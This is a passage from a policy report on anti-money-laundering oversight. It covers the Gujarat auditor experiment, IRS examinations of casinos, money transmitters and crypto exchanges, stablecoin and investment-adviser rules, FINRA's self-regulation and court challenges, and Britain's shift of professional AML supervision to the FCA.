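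The two monitors may not have failed. A monitor reviews systems and does not approve each transaction, and one of the two may have warned the government in private. But a monitor depends on an agency willing to act on its reports, and outsiders can't check whether the agency does.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

The best evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

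The researchers worked with the regulator and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so that a plant could not reward a favorable report.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
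- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. The repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limits.

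Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest effect that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator had not raised its penalties, so more truthful reports alone seem to have made plants expect trouble from the regulator. Most evidence about bank consultants lacks this link between better reports and behavior, as nobody has measured whether better reports reduce crime.

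The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment may have had little effect without the repeat measurements, or vice versa. It is also easier to check a smoke reading than a judgment that a transaction is suspicious, since two competent analysts can disagree about the same wire transfer. Still, the conflict of interest is much the same, and a regulator can have someone review a closed alert again.

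### What the same cures would cost in banking

Repeat checks are probably the cheapest part for compute regulators to copy. Suppose Tern River's consultant closes 5,700 of its 6,000 alerts without recommending a report, and the FDIC rereads 150 of those at random. At two hours each and $200 an hour, this costs $60,000, or 2.5 percent of the cost of the original review. If the consultant wrongly closed 3 percent of the alerts, the FDIC would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the consultant hid a single embarrassing case, the chance of finding it would be under 3 percent. Rereading alerts would also have missed what Deloitte and PwC did, because each changed the text of a report, and a regulator needs the earlier drafts to detect that.

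Random assignment would be harder for banks because far fewer firms can review a global bank than can measure smoke, and several of those may already work for the bank. Cherkasky had to start a company to avoid such a conflict. A random draw could also assign a specialist in small credit unions to a crypto exchange. Regulators could draw only from qualified firms without conflicts, but that might leave only two or three for the largest banks.

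A central pool doesn't need random assignment. The bank could pay its regulator, which would choose the consultant and pay the bills. The regulator would then have to negotiate fees and manage contracts, and might need new legal authority to handle the money. It would also share the blame if the review was done badly, which would give it its own reason to accept reassuring findings.

Under section 166 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, financial regulators can require a report from a "skilled person," such as an accountant or a compliance consultant. The regulator sets the scope and can approve the firm's choice of skilled person or, since 2013, appoint one itself. The firm pays in both cases, but its contract must allow the skilled person to speak directly to the regulator. Regulators don't have to prove wrongdoing first, so they can order a review of a bank's customer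 checks while a problem is still small.

British regulators thus have more control over the choice than the OCC usually does, at little cost to themselves. The bank pays even if the reviewers find nothing serious, which can be a heavy expense for a small firm. Many of the consulting firms that supply skilled persons also sell other services to banks. No experiment like Gujarat's appears to have tested whether direct appointment makes skilled persons' reports more candid. At HSBC, Cherkasky was both the American monitor and the British skilled person, and the British role continued after the American settlement expired in December 2017. HSBC therefore didn't have to explain itself to two sets of outsiders, but both governments relied on the same person's judgment.

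## Bringing casinos, money transmitters and crypto exchanges under examination

Banks already had charters, supervisors and visiting examiners when Congress passed the BSA in 1970, yet the government was slow to check whether they obeyed it. In 1986 GAO found that the agencies still gave BSA examinations a low priority. Casinos, money transmitters and crypto exchanges started with much less. For an agency to examine any of them, five things had to exist:

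- a legal definition, so that a business knows whether the law covers it
- a register that tells the agency which firms exist and where they are
- an examiner with the power to see a firm's records and enough staff to visit
- a manual, without which two examiners may judge the same firm differently
- a credible penalty for firms that ignore what the examiner finds

### Nevada's separate system

A launderer can buy casino chips with drug money, gamble a little and leave with a check from the casino. In 1985 the Treasury therefore defined casinos with more than $1 million in annual gaming revenue as financial institutions and made them report cash transactions above $10,000. States already licensed casinos, so the Treasury did not have to build a register. Casinos had no federal supervisor, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) became their examiner.

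Nevada's casinos fought the rule for 18 months and won an exemption, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Senator Paul Laxalt called the deal "a state system that will accomplish the federal objective." The Treasury exempted the casinos from its cash reporting and recordkeeping rules as long as Nevada's Regulation 6A met BSA requirements, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Patriot Act alters landscape*. The casinos filed their cash reports with the Nevada Gaming Control Board, where the IRS could see them, according to the legal website Gambling and the Law.

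Nevada's inspectors already visited the casinos to check the games and the taxes, and Regulation 6A prohibited some cash transactions that the federal rules only required casinos to report. In 2003 the state fined the Mirage $5 million for failing to file about 15,000 cash reports. But Nevada depended on the casinos for much of its tax revenue, which gave it a reason to go easy on them.

Suspicious activity reports led to the end of the exemption. In September 2002 the Treasury announced that casinos would have to file them, and it refused to let Nevada handle these reports too, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *U.S. Department of Treasury's Denial of Request to Expand Nevada's Exemption* (2003). Nevada's casinos then followed state rules for reporting cash transactions and federal rules for reporting suspicious activity. The state ended this arrangement by repealing Regulation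 6A in September 2006, effective June 30, 2007, according to the Board's *Repeal of NGC Regulation 6A and Impending Termination of Nevada's Exemption* (2006). In March 2007, FinCEN and the IRS ran one-day courses in Las Vegas and Carson City whose topics included what happens in an examination.

### Warnings at the Taj Mahal

*The Internal Revenue Service's Bank Secrecy Act Program Has Minimal Impact* (2018), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, lists 203 casino examinations that the IRS closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. Of these, 96 were in Nevada, 51 were at tribal casinos and 56 were at other casinos and card clubs. The United States had about 600 casinos and similar businesses in the early 2000s, and more by 2014. At its 2014 to 2016 pace, the IRS would have needed about nine years to examine 600 of them once, while bank examiners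 usually return every 12 to 18 months.

Repeated examinations did not always bring a casino into compliance. FinCEN fined the Trump Taj Mahal in Atlantic City $477,700 in 1998 for failing to report cash transactions, and IRS examiners found violations there from 2003 onward. The casino still had no effective AML program when FinCEN fined it $10 million in March 2015.

That was one of several large penalties in the 2010s. In 2013 Las Vegas Sands agreed to give up $47.4 million because it had not promptly reported a gambler whom the authorities later linked to drug trafficking. In June 2015 FinCEN fined the Tinian Dynasty, a casino in the Northern Mariana Islands, $75 million for having no AML program and failing to file thousands of cash reports. Three months later FinCEN fined Caesars Palace $8 million, partly because the casino had hardly watched its richest customers in private gambling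 rooms.

Casinos had a definition, a register and an examiner decades before they had much reason to fear a penalty. Even the large fines did not solve the problem. In 2024 a court sentenced Scott Sibella, a former president of the MGM Grand, for failing to report an illegal bookmaker's gambling. The Nevada Independent's *Is Nevada's 'gold standard' of gaming regulation in jeopardy* traced the industry's unease to the 2007 change.

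### Finding 160,000 small businesses

Money transmitters are harder to find. They belong to a legal category, money services businesses, that also includes check cashers, currency exchangers and sellers of money orders. Sending money has no minimum amount, and the threshold for check cashing is $1,000 per customer per day, so a grocer who cashes a single $1,200 paycheck can fall into the category.

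In 1994 Congress required money services businesses to register with the Treasury, but the deadline was not until the end of 2001. Shops that act only as agents for a larger company, such as Western Union, do not have to register, but the company must keep a list of them. The requirement to have an AML program took effect in July 2002. By then the IRS was responsible for more than 160,000 money services businesses, many of which had probably never heard of the BSA.

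The IRS had held the power to examine these businesses since December 1992, but others soon doubted that it was the right agency. The PATRIOT Act required the Treasury Department to report on whether it was still "reasonable and efficient" for the IRS to do the job. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Bank Secrecy Act Requirements* noted in 2004 that Treasury investigations had repeatedly found failings in the IRS's program. New York's banking superintendent wanted Congress to let the states enforce the Bank Secrecy Act themselves. In December 2006 GAO found that the IRS still lacked an effective compliance program, according to Squire's *FinCEN, IRS Fail To Coordinate AML Efforts, GAO says*.

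FinCEN and the IRS did not publish an examination manual for money services businesses until December 2008, sixteen years after the IRS received authority to examine them. The manual adapted the methods of the bank manual to firms whose customers often come in once and never open an account. An examiner might check, for example, whether a shop recorded the identity of everyone who sent $3,000 or more. In July 2011 FinCEN issued a clearer definition of which businesses the rules cover, as GAO had requested in its 2006 report. GAO also prompted the IRS to study whether tax data could help it find firms that had never registered.

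IRS examiners now also follow a chapter of the agency's internal manual that covers their work from planning to closing. The latest version took effect on March 24 (IRS, 2026).

### A letter and no fine

According to TIGTA's 2018 audit, the IRS closed 23,043 examinations of non-bank firms for BSA compliance from fiscal year 2014 through 2016, or about 7,700 a year. If there were still 160,000 firms, the IRS would examine each one about once every 21 years. This estimate is rough because the count of firms is older than the audit. Over the same three years, the IRS cut its BSA program staff, including managers and support staff, from the equivalent of 375 full-time employees to 288.

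The examinations were small, with labor averaging roughly $3,650 each and totaling about $84 million. More than 8,300 were of transmitters' agents, and only about 200 were of the transmitters themselves. An examiner who visits a grocery that serves as an agent can check whether the owner asks for identification. But if a customer splits $12,000 among six groceries, only the transmitter that runs the network can see all six transfers. The IRS would probably have learned more by moving staff from agents to transmitters, though agents have their own legal duties and someone has to check that they meet them.

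TIGTA drew a random sample of 140 closed cases. Examiners had found 383 violations in 105 of them, and each time the business received a letter and no fine. The IRS cannot impose civil penalties for these violations and must refer cases to FinCEN, which wants referrals only for serious or willful violations. The IRS referred none of the 105. FinCEN imposed no penalties for negligence in the three years. It imposed about $29 million for willful violations, but TIGTA found long delays in referrals. The IRS's own criminal investigators turned down most of the cases the program sent them.

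Of the 105 firms with violations, 43 had been reviewed before. Of those 43, 41 had violations in the earlier review too, and 26 had the same violations both times. Two examiners told the auditors that such reviews were a "waste of time."

These figures look worse than they are because TIGTA looked for repeat offenders only among firms that had failed their latest review, which excluded any firm that failed once and then improved. The 41 firms show that many businesses ignored the letter, but not that most did.

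TIGTA wanted the IRS either to work with FinCEN on the authority to fine firms or to move the staff to more productive work. The IRS replied that changing its authority was outside its control, and that FinCEN meant to keep that power so that all firms would face the same standard. The IRS also objected that TIGTA had assumed every violation deserved a fine.

Fines at the lowest level would have changed little anyway. The penalty for negligence was up to $500 per violation, so the 105 firms would have owed at most about $1,800 each on average. Spread over 21 years, that is less than $100 a year, far less than the cost of training a cashier. FinCEN could add up to $50,000 for a pattern of negligence, which would matter to a small shop, but it would deter only owners who believed FinCEN might impose it.

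### Forty-eight states and one payment app

Nearly every state also licenses money transmitters. To get a license, a company usually has to show that it is solvent, post a bond and identify its owners. State examiners then check its finances and its AML program together, as bank examiners do.

A national company could face dozens of state examinations, plus one by the IRS. In 2009 GAO reported that the IRS had not fully coordinated its examination schedule with the states. Congress let the Treasury rely on state examinations in 2014. In 2020 the states began to examine the largest companies jointly, with one team reporting to all the states.

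States can also impose penalties without asking FinCEN. In January 2025 regulators in 48 states fined Block, the owner of the payment service Cash App, $80 million for weak AML controls. Block had to hire a consultant to review its program, report to the states within nine months and correct any problems within another year. The states have therefore supplied the power to penalize that the IRS lacked, at least for companies large enough to hold many licenses, but a corner shop that acts as an agent usually holds none.

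### Crypto exchanges after 2013

FinCEN brought crypto exchanges under the BSA without a new law. In a few pages of guidance issued in March 2013, it classified businesses that exchange virtual currency for customers as money transmitters, and people who buy bitcoin to pay for goods as only users. Exchanges therefore had to register and were subject to examination.

The IRS was the examiner, though, and it was not ready. It planned no examinations of virtual currency firms in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, seven in 2016 and 12 in 2017. One IRS database shows eight completed by the end of 2016, but TIGTA warns that the IRS cannot supply reliable figures. The IRS completed six in 2017. By August 2017, examiners had a list of 115 virtual currency firms, 96 of which had not yet been selected for examination. TIGTA had also urged the IRS in 2016 to include its BSA staff in planning on virtual currency,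 but a year later the IRS had not done so.

New York, by contrast, requires crypto companies to obtain a license before they serve customers in the state. Its BitLicense rule, issued in June 2015, also requires state examiners to visit each licensed company at least once every two calendar years. Several exchanges stopped serving New Yorkers instead of applying. Customers had less choice as a result, but the few companies that were licensed had agreed to be examined.

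Neither system reaches an exchange that never registers, because it isn't on any list of firms to examine. The government has mainly prosecuted or fined such firms. In July 2017 FinCEN fined BTC-e $110 million. The foreign exchange had served Americans for years without registering, and two years after the fine the government was still suing to collect it. In early 2025 two much larger foreign exchanges, KuCoin and OKX, pleaded guilty to operating unlicensed money transmitting businesses. KuCoin agreed to pay about $297 million and OKX about $504 million. Binance had made a similar plea in 2023. These penalties give other exchanges a good reason to register, but most came after the firms had served Americans for years.

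### What examiners found at Coinbase

Coinbase, the largest US exchange, registered with FinCEN and obtained New York's license in January 2017, as the law required. The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), the agency that fined the three consulting firms, examined it in 2020 for a period ending in December 2019. Examiners found serious weaknesses in how Coinbase identified its customers, assessed their risk and monitored their transactions.

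Coinbase agreed to make improvements, but crypto prices soared and new customers arrived faster than the compliance staff could check them. By late 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, and more than 14,000 customers were waiting for the closer review that high-risk accounts require. Coinbase filed some suspicious activity reports with the government months after it first noticed the activity. In one case a man posing as a company's representative opened an account in the company's name and moved more than $150 million he had stolen from the company.

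DFS opened an enforcement investigation of Coinbase in 2021. In February 2022, while it was still investigating, it made the company accept an outside monitor. The case ended in January 2023, when Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on its program over two years.

All five conditions were in place here, and examiners found the problem before a prosecutor did, but the examination did not stop it from growing for more than a year afterwards. DFS could have limited new accounts until Coinbase cleared its alerts, much as the OCC later capped TD Bank's assets. That would have been a drastic step against a fast-growing company, but the growth had overwhelmed the compliance staff.

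### The stablecoin law

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 treats licensed issuers of payment stablecoins as financial institutions under the BSA. From January 18, 2027, nobody may issue such a coin in the United States without a federal or state license (Thomson Reuters, *Treasury Proposes Rules Defining Stablecoin Issuance, Sales in U.S*). Congress defined which issuers are covered and created a register of them in the same law, before most had faced a bank-style examination.

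The bank agencies will examine the stablecoin issuers they supervise. But issuers with up to $10 billion of coins outstanding, and larger ones that receive a waiver, may have only a state supervisor. FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to make the IRS the federal AML examiner for these state-supervised issuers, according to KPMG's *GENIUS Act* (2026). The IRS, whose examination program recently spent about $3,650 of labor on an average examination, would then have to examine companies with billions of dollars of coins in circulation. It would need specialists it did not appear to have in 2017.

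The states would keep their own examiners, but to qualify under the act, a state's rules must be "substantially similar" to the federal ones. The Treasury has proposed a test of similarity and says a state that allows examinations only with the issuer's consent would probably fail it, according to American Banker's *Treasury outlines state v. federal stablecoin oversight balance*.

Examiners may also learn little about who holds a stablecoin by examining its issuer. Many issuers deal directly with only a few large companies, often exchanges, which then pass the coins on to everyone else, according to FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). In June the agencies proposed that issuers identify only their direct customers. They rejected a duty to identify every holder as unfeasible, according to Sanneh's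 *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026). Issuers would have to be able to freeze coins anywhere but would not have to watch for suspicious transfers between other people. An issuer could therefore have excellent files on 30 exchanges and know nothing about millions of holders. This arrangement is sensible if the exchanges check their own customers, but it is much weaker if an exchange is in a country that does not require those checks.

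The rules will not all be ready when the GENIUS Act takes effect. The OCC issued its main stablecoin rule in October 2026 but left AML and sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). FinCEN's program rule would take effect 12 months after it becomes final, so even if it were finalized in December 2026, it would not apply until December 2027. KPMG notes that stablecoin issuers are already covered by the BSA as money transmitters, so they will still have AML duties in the meantime. FinCEN's rule would also give issuers the higher enforcement threshold that the agency has proposed for banks.

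### The investment advisers' reprieve

Investment advisers manage money for clients, including wealthy foreigners, and a bank may know only the adviser's fund, not the clients behind it. FinCEN first proposed requiring advisers to have AML programs in 2003, withdrew the proposal in 2008 and made another in 2015. It published a final rule in September 2024, which was due to take effect on January 1, 2026.

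In July 2025, the Treasury announced that it would postpone the rule and reconsider whom it should cover (FinCEN, *Treasury Announces Postponement and Reopening of Investment Adviser Rule*, 2025). FinCEN made the delay final on December 31, 2025, one day before the rule would have taken effect, and moved the effective date to January 1, 2028. FinCEN said it wanted to reduce unnecessary or duplicative burdens and better balance costs and benefits (ThinkAdvisor, *Treasury's Crime Unit Delays AML Rule for Advisors*, 2025). That concern is fair for small advisers, who hold little cash and whose clients' money usually sits at a bank that already checks it.

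But advisers were easier to bring under examination than any industry above. They already register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which already examines them and would have taken on the AML work. They lacked only a legal duty to run an AML program. The delay also makes the next deadline less credible, because an adviser who paid for a program in 2025 gained nothing over one who waited.

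FinCEN has also dropped planned rules on crypto. On October 5, 2026, it withdrew proposals on payments to wallets that customers control themselves and on services that mix coins to hide their origin (FinCEN, 2026). In November it dropped a six-year-old plan to collect more information about cross-border transfers, including crypto, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. Exchanges keep their existing duties and will still be examined, but examiners won't have these additional requirements to check.

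### How long each industry waited

The time between a legal duty and the first real examination depends on which examinations count as real. A visit is a weak candidate if the examiner had no method in common with other examiners, or if no audit mentions the visit. The dates below use the best evidence available for each industry.

| Industry | Legal duty | Evidence of examination | Approximate gap |
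|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 1970 | Still a low priority for the agencies in 1986 | More than 16 years to regular, serious review |
| Nevada casinos | 1985, under state rules | State checks from the start; full federal rules from July 2007 | 22 years to full federal coverage |
| Money transmitters | AML programs from 2002 | IRS visits from the start, but no common manual until December 2008 | 6 years |
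| Crypto exchanges | March 2013 | A few IRS examinations in fiscal years 2015 and 2016 | 2 years to the first, much longer for most |
| Investment advisers | January 2028, if FinCEN keeps the date | None for AML programs | At least 24 years from the first proposal |

Crypto exchanges came under examination fastest because FinCEN placed them in an existing category that already had an examiner. That somewhat overstates the speed, since most of the firms on the IRS's list had still not been examined four years later.

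### Few, licensed and visible?

Bringing firms under examination seems to work where they are few, licensed and visible, as casinos are, unlike corner shops. TIGTA's *Indian Tribal Noncompliance With the Bank Secrecy Act Is Effectively Identified* (2008) found that the IRS was effective at spotting and addressing violations in tribal gaming, then a $25 billion industry. Ten years later, TIGTA found that IRS examinations had minimal impact overall. The two findings are compatible because casinos made up less than 1 percent of the cases in the later audit, so a random sample of 140 cases would contain about one casino.

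The Taj Mahal casino was licensed, conspicuous and often examined, yet it kept breaking the rules for more than a decade. Its visibility got it examined, but the early findings brought only light penalties. Crypto exchanges were also few in number, but in 2017 the IRS had not begun examining most of the 115 it knew about. Investment advisers are licensed and visible too, but political support for covering them collapsed before the first examination.

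Having few firms to supervise therefore makes them easier to reach but doesn't make them change, which requires a penalty they expect to pay. Licensing probably matters more, because a state that can suspend a license has a threat the IRS never had. Casinos may also have a better record because gaming regulators were already on site for other reasons. These cases don't show how much licensing and on-site regulators each contributed, because every licensed casino has both. The difference would matter for cloud companies, because the largest are few and easy to find but need no license to rent out computing power.

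## Letting an industry body do the examining

The IRS never had enough examiners to visit money transmitters regularly. By contrast, the more than 3,000 brokerage firms in the United States pay for their own main examiner, a private body called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which means it writes and enforces rules for its industry while a government agency, in this case the SEC, oversees it.

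### Why brokers have to join

New York securities traders agreed on their own rules in the 1790s, and early stock exchanges could expel members who broke them. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts this history in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024). Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the stock market crash, but the agency was poorly equipped to police trading outside the exchanges. In 1938 Congress decided against enlarging it and let associations of brokers do most of that policing under the SEC's supervision.

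Congress later strengthened both the SEC's control over the associations and the associations' power over firms. Since 1975 the associations have needed the SEC's approval to change their rules, and the SEC can rewrite those rules itself. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all securities firms. FINRA, formed by a merger in 2007, is now the only such association, so a firm it expels generally cannot trade securities.

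Compulsory membership gives FINRA its power to examine. It cannot issue subpoenas, but its rules require members to hand over records and answer questions, and it can suspend or expel those that refuse. It can also discipline people who never registered. A routine FINRA examination helped uncover misconduct by Eric Smith, who controlled a brokerage but had not registered with FINRA. FINRA barred him from the industry and ordered him to repay $130,000 to four investors. A federal appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over him in 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

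A member that contests a charge first goes before a FINRA hearing panel. It can appeal the panel's decision to a second FINRA body, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals. FINRA's board may also review the second body's decisions. The SEC reviews the record independently and can change or cancel the penalty.

FINRA receives no federal money and relies on members' fees and fines. It keeps the fines, which could tempt it to impose more of them. To limit that temptation, its board restricts what the fine money can pay for, and FINRA publishes an itemized account each year.

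### A broker's AML review beside a bank's

The Treasury gave the SEC authority to examine brokers under the BSA. FINRA examines them under its own Rule 3310, which requires each firm to have a written AML program approved by senior management. The program has much the same parts as a bank's.

The reviews differ more than the rules do:

| | Bank | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of examination | Usually every 12 to 18 months | Every one to four years, depending on risk |
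| AML review | Required by statute in each examination | Part of a broader review that FINRA plans by risk |
| Firm's own independent testing | No fixed interval | Every calendar year for most firms |
| Public handbook for examiners | The FFIEC manual | Nothing as detailed |
| What the public can see | Formal orders and fines | Settlements and disciplinary decisions, including those against individuals |

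A low-risk broker can go four years between FINRA's visits. The annual test partly makes up for this, but the firm chooses the tester. If Tern River were a broker, its auditor would have tested the program every year and could still have missed the foreign wires each time.

FINRA examiners also sample accounts and transactions, but they look for some different schemes, which a filter for cash deposits would miss. For example, a launderer may use a brokerage account to buy and sell thinly traded shares at prices arranged with an accomplice, so that the money looks like a trading profit. A hacker may also take over a customer's account.

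Examination reports are confidential for both brokers and banks. But when FINRA disciplines a firm, it publishes the findings, and investors can look up the firm's past penalties in BrokerCheck, a free public database that member firms must link to from their websites.

### Robinhood and a much smaller firm

In March 2025 FINRA fined two companies belonging to Robinhood, the stock-trading app, $26 million. Their AML programs had failed to detect, investigate or report manipulative trading, suspicious movements of money and hackers' takeovers of customers' accounts. One of the companies had also opened thousands of accounts without reasonably verifying who the customers were.

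The fine covered other failings too, such as a trade-processing system that slowed badly in January 2021 and misleading posts by influencers Robinhood had paid, so nobody can tell how much of it was for AML. Robinhood also had to pay customers $3.75 million over canceled orders. It settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to certify that it had fixed the problems.

FINRA had already imposed a record $70 million penalty on Robinhood in 2021 (Chmiel, 2025, *Five Years After GameStop Chaos, Robinhood Again Sanctioned by FINRA*). The 2025 fine equaled less than 1 percent of the parent company's 2024 revenue of about $2.95 billion.

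In the same month, FINRA fined Network 1 Financial Securities, a New Jersey broker, $400,000 under Rule 3310. According to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions May 2025* (2025), the firm also had to keep paying an outside consultant to review how it detected suspicious activity, complied with the BSA and monitored its customers. FINRA suspended the firm's AML officer for three months from that role and from any supervisory role at a member firm.

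A company's shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while a suspension falls on the person who ran the program. The risk of suspension gives AML officers a strong reason to speak up about problems, but suspending an officer whose bosses refused to pay for more staff could be unfair.

### What the industry's money buys

Supporters of the model argue that an industry body knows its industry better than a general agency does. FINRA examines only brokers, whereas the IRS's BSA staff had to cover casinos, corner shops and crypto exchanges. FINRA also sets its own salaries, so it can compete with Wall Street for specialists. But the SEC and the bank agencies are also allowed to pay more than the ordinary federal scale, so a government can compete for specialists without creating a private body.

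The strongest advantage of an industry body is steady funding. The IRS's BSA program shrank while thousands of firms waited for an examination, but Congress does not fund FINRA and so cannot cut its budget. FINRA's income depends on the firms it examines, but they must pay whether or not they like the results.

It is harder to show that FINRA acts quickly. It can hold an expedited hearing within ten days of notifying a member, but it did not punish Robinhood until more than four years after the system failure of January 2021. It filed a complaint against another broker, Alpine Securities, in August 2019, and the hearing panel did not decide the case until March 2022. New York's regulator took about as long to penalize Coinbase after examining it in 2020.

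Critics suspect that an industry body goes easy on its largest members, which pay the most in fees. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members, and the Robinhood penalties show that it does punish big firms. But expulsion is a more realistic threat to a small broker than to one with millions of customers. Government agencies face the same difficulty, since the OCC has never closed a large bank for laundering. In 2026 FINRA appeared open to outside recommendations for changing how it brings cases, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*. Experts expected the changes to give firms more transparency and make it easier to earn credit for cooperating. The changes may be fairer to firms, but an industry body has an obvious reason to welcome changes that help its members.

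The evidence on accountability is mixed. In Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in other challenges to FINRA, calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because the SEC relies on a record that FINRA compiled. The SEC does sometimes overrule FINRA. It threw out $1.6 million in fines against Scottsdale Capital Advisors and three of its officers, and a lifetime ban on the firm's founder. But the firm's lawyers called this "extremely rare," according to The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine*. Reversals could be rare because FINRA usually gets its cases right or because the SEC seldom reviews them closely.

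A private body also has weaker access to government intelligence. Under federal rules, a broker must show its suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, the police and the SEC when they ask, but to FINRA only at the SEC's request. FINRA can manage this obstacle because the SEC can make such requests routine, but the problem was more serious in Britain.

### Alpine's case against FINRA

Alpine used to charge customers $100 a year for an account. After losing money in 2018, it raised the fee to $5,000 a month. FINRA's panel found that the firm had charged unfair prices and misused customers' property, and ordered it to stop, repay more than $2.3 million and leave the industry. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold, and sued FINRA in October 2022. In April 2023 FINRA began an expedited proceeding to expel the firm, alleging more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop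 and over $4 million in improper charges.

Alpine argued that FINRA was unconstitutional whichever way a court classified it. If it was part of the government, the government should appoint its officers, and if it was private, Congress had given it too much public power. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help a government agency regulate only if the agency keeps the final say.

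In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit gave Alpine a narrow win, barring FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline to request a review had passed. An expedited expulsion would otherwise take effect immediately, before the SEC had considered the merits, and a broker could go out of business while it waited. In one earlier case, the SEC had taken more than two years to affirm a ban. The court did not block other penalties, reasoning that FINRA can return a fine but cannot bring back a company that has closed. One judge dissented and would have stopped the whole proceeding.

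The ruling was preliminary, because the court decided only that Alpine would probably succeed on this point. FINRA has since changed its rules so that an expedited expulsion must wait for the SEC, as AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge in June 2025.

On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the suit. She held that FINRA is a private body, that its officers need no presidential appointment, and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. She did not decide whether Alpine was entitled to a jury trial, because that claim must go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal.

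The jury question may be the greater threat to FINRA. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must go to a jury when it seeks fines for securities fraud. Smith raised that ruling against FINRA too late, but the appeals court remarked that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) reports that another broker, Boustead Securities, has sued in Delaware, arguing that FINRA's public complaint alone can cut a firm off from the market before the SEC gets involved.

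A government agency must be able to change the rules and decisions of any similar body, and it should review any order that would close a company before the order takes effect. A voluntary body would raise fewer of these constitutional problems because a company could leave it and stay in business, but a company could also leave to avoid an examination.

### Why Britain is taking the work back

Britain has relied on industry bodies much more heavily. Lawyers and accountants can help launderers by setting up companies or handling the money in a property sale, so British law requires many of them to check their clients. Until now, 22 professional bodies have supervised most of these firms. The tax authority, HMRC, supervises other accountants and company service providers, which brings the total to 23 supervisors for about 60,000 firms.

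In 2018 FATF criticized Britain's supervision of these professions. The same year, the government set up the Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) to oversee the professional bodies that supervise them. OPBAS is part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which already supervises banks' anti-money-laundering programs.

Standards improved slowly. In its 2023/24 report, OPBAS assessed nine bodies and found none fully effective in every area, according to the Law Gazette. The bodies shared intelligence inconsistently, and the number and value of their fines had fallen from the year before, the New Law Journal (2024) reported. The next report, published in March 2026, found the bodies more effective than at any time since 2018 but still too weak at enforcement, according to the FCA's *OPBAS identifies areas where anti-money laundering supervisors can improve*.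 OPBAS also worried that some bodies were reluctant to act against their own members because they were both membership organizations and supervisors.

OPBAS was also slow to use its own powers. It took its first enforcement action against a professional body only in the year before that report, according to Radmore's *OPBAS report says “room for improvement”*.

The Treasury had asked for views on four options in 2023 and received 95 responses. It could strengthen OPBAS, merge the 22 bodies into a few, create a single public supervisor for the professions, or make one public body responsible for all AML supervision, including of banks. Lawyers and accountants mostly wanted to strengthen OPBAS. Financial firms, public agencies and civil society groups mostly preferred a single supervisor for the professions.

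In October 2025 the UK government chose the FCA as the single supervisor. *Reform of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Supervision Regime* (2025) argues that 23 supervisors inevitably apply the rules inconsistently and make it harder to work with the police. One supervisor could send its staff wherever the risk is highest among all 60,000 firms. The government also expects a public body to share intelligence more easily and punish offenders more firmly. OPBAS will lose its current function once the transfer is complete.

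The claim about firmer punishment needs caution. HMRC, the one public supervisor in this group, issued 336 penalties from April to September 2025, according to figures quoted in RegTech Analyst's *OPBAS report exposes persistent AML compliance gaps*. Only 33 were for substantive failures such as poor customer checks, and most of the rest were for not registering properly. Some professional bodies also lacked strong powers, which may partly explain their apparent leniency. Legal Futures' *"Significant weaknesses" in legal regulators' approach to money laundering* reports that for years the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales could fine an ordinary law firm no more than £2,000 without going to a tribunal.

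The transfer needs an act of Parliament. The House of Lords has passed the bill, and it was in committee in the House of Commons on November 27, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). *FCA to start taking on AML oversight from 2028* (Rose, 2026) reports that the government expects the FCA to take on its first firms before the end of 2028 and the rest by mid-2030. The transfer would then finish 12 years after FATF's criticism.

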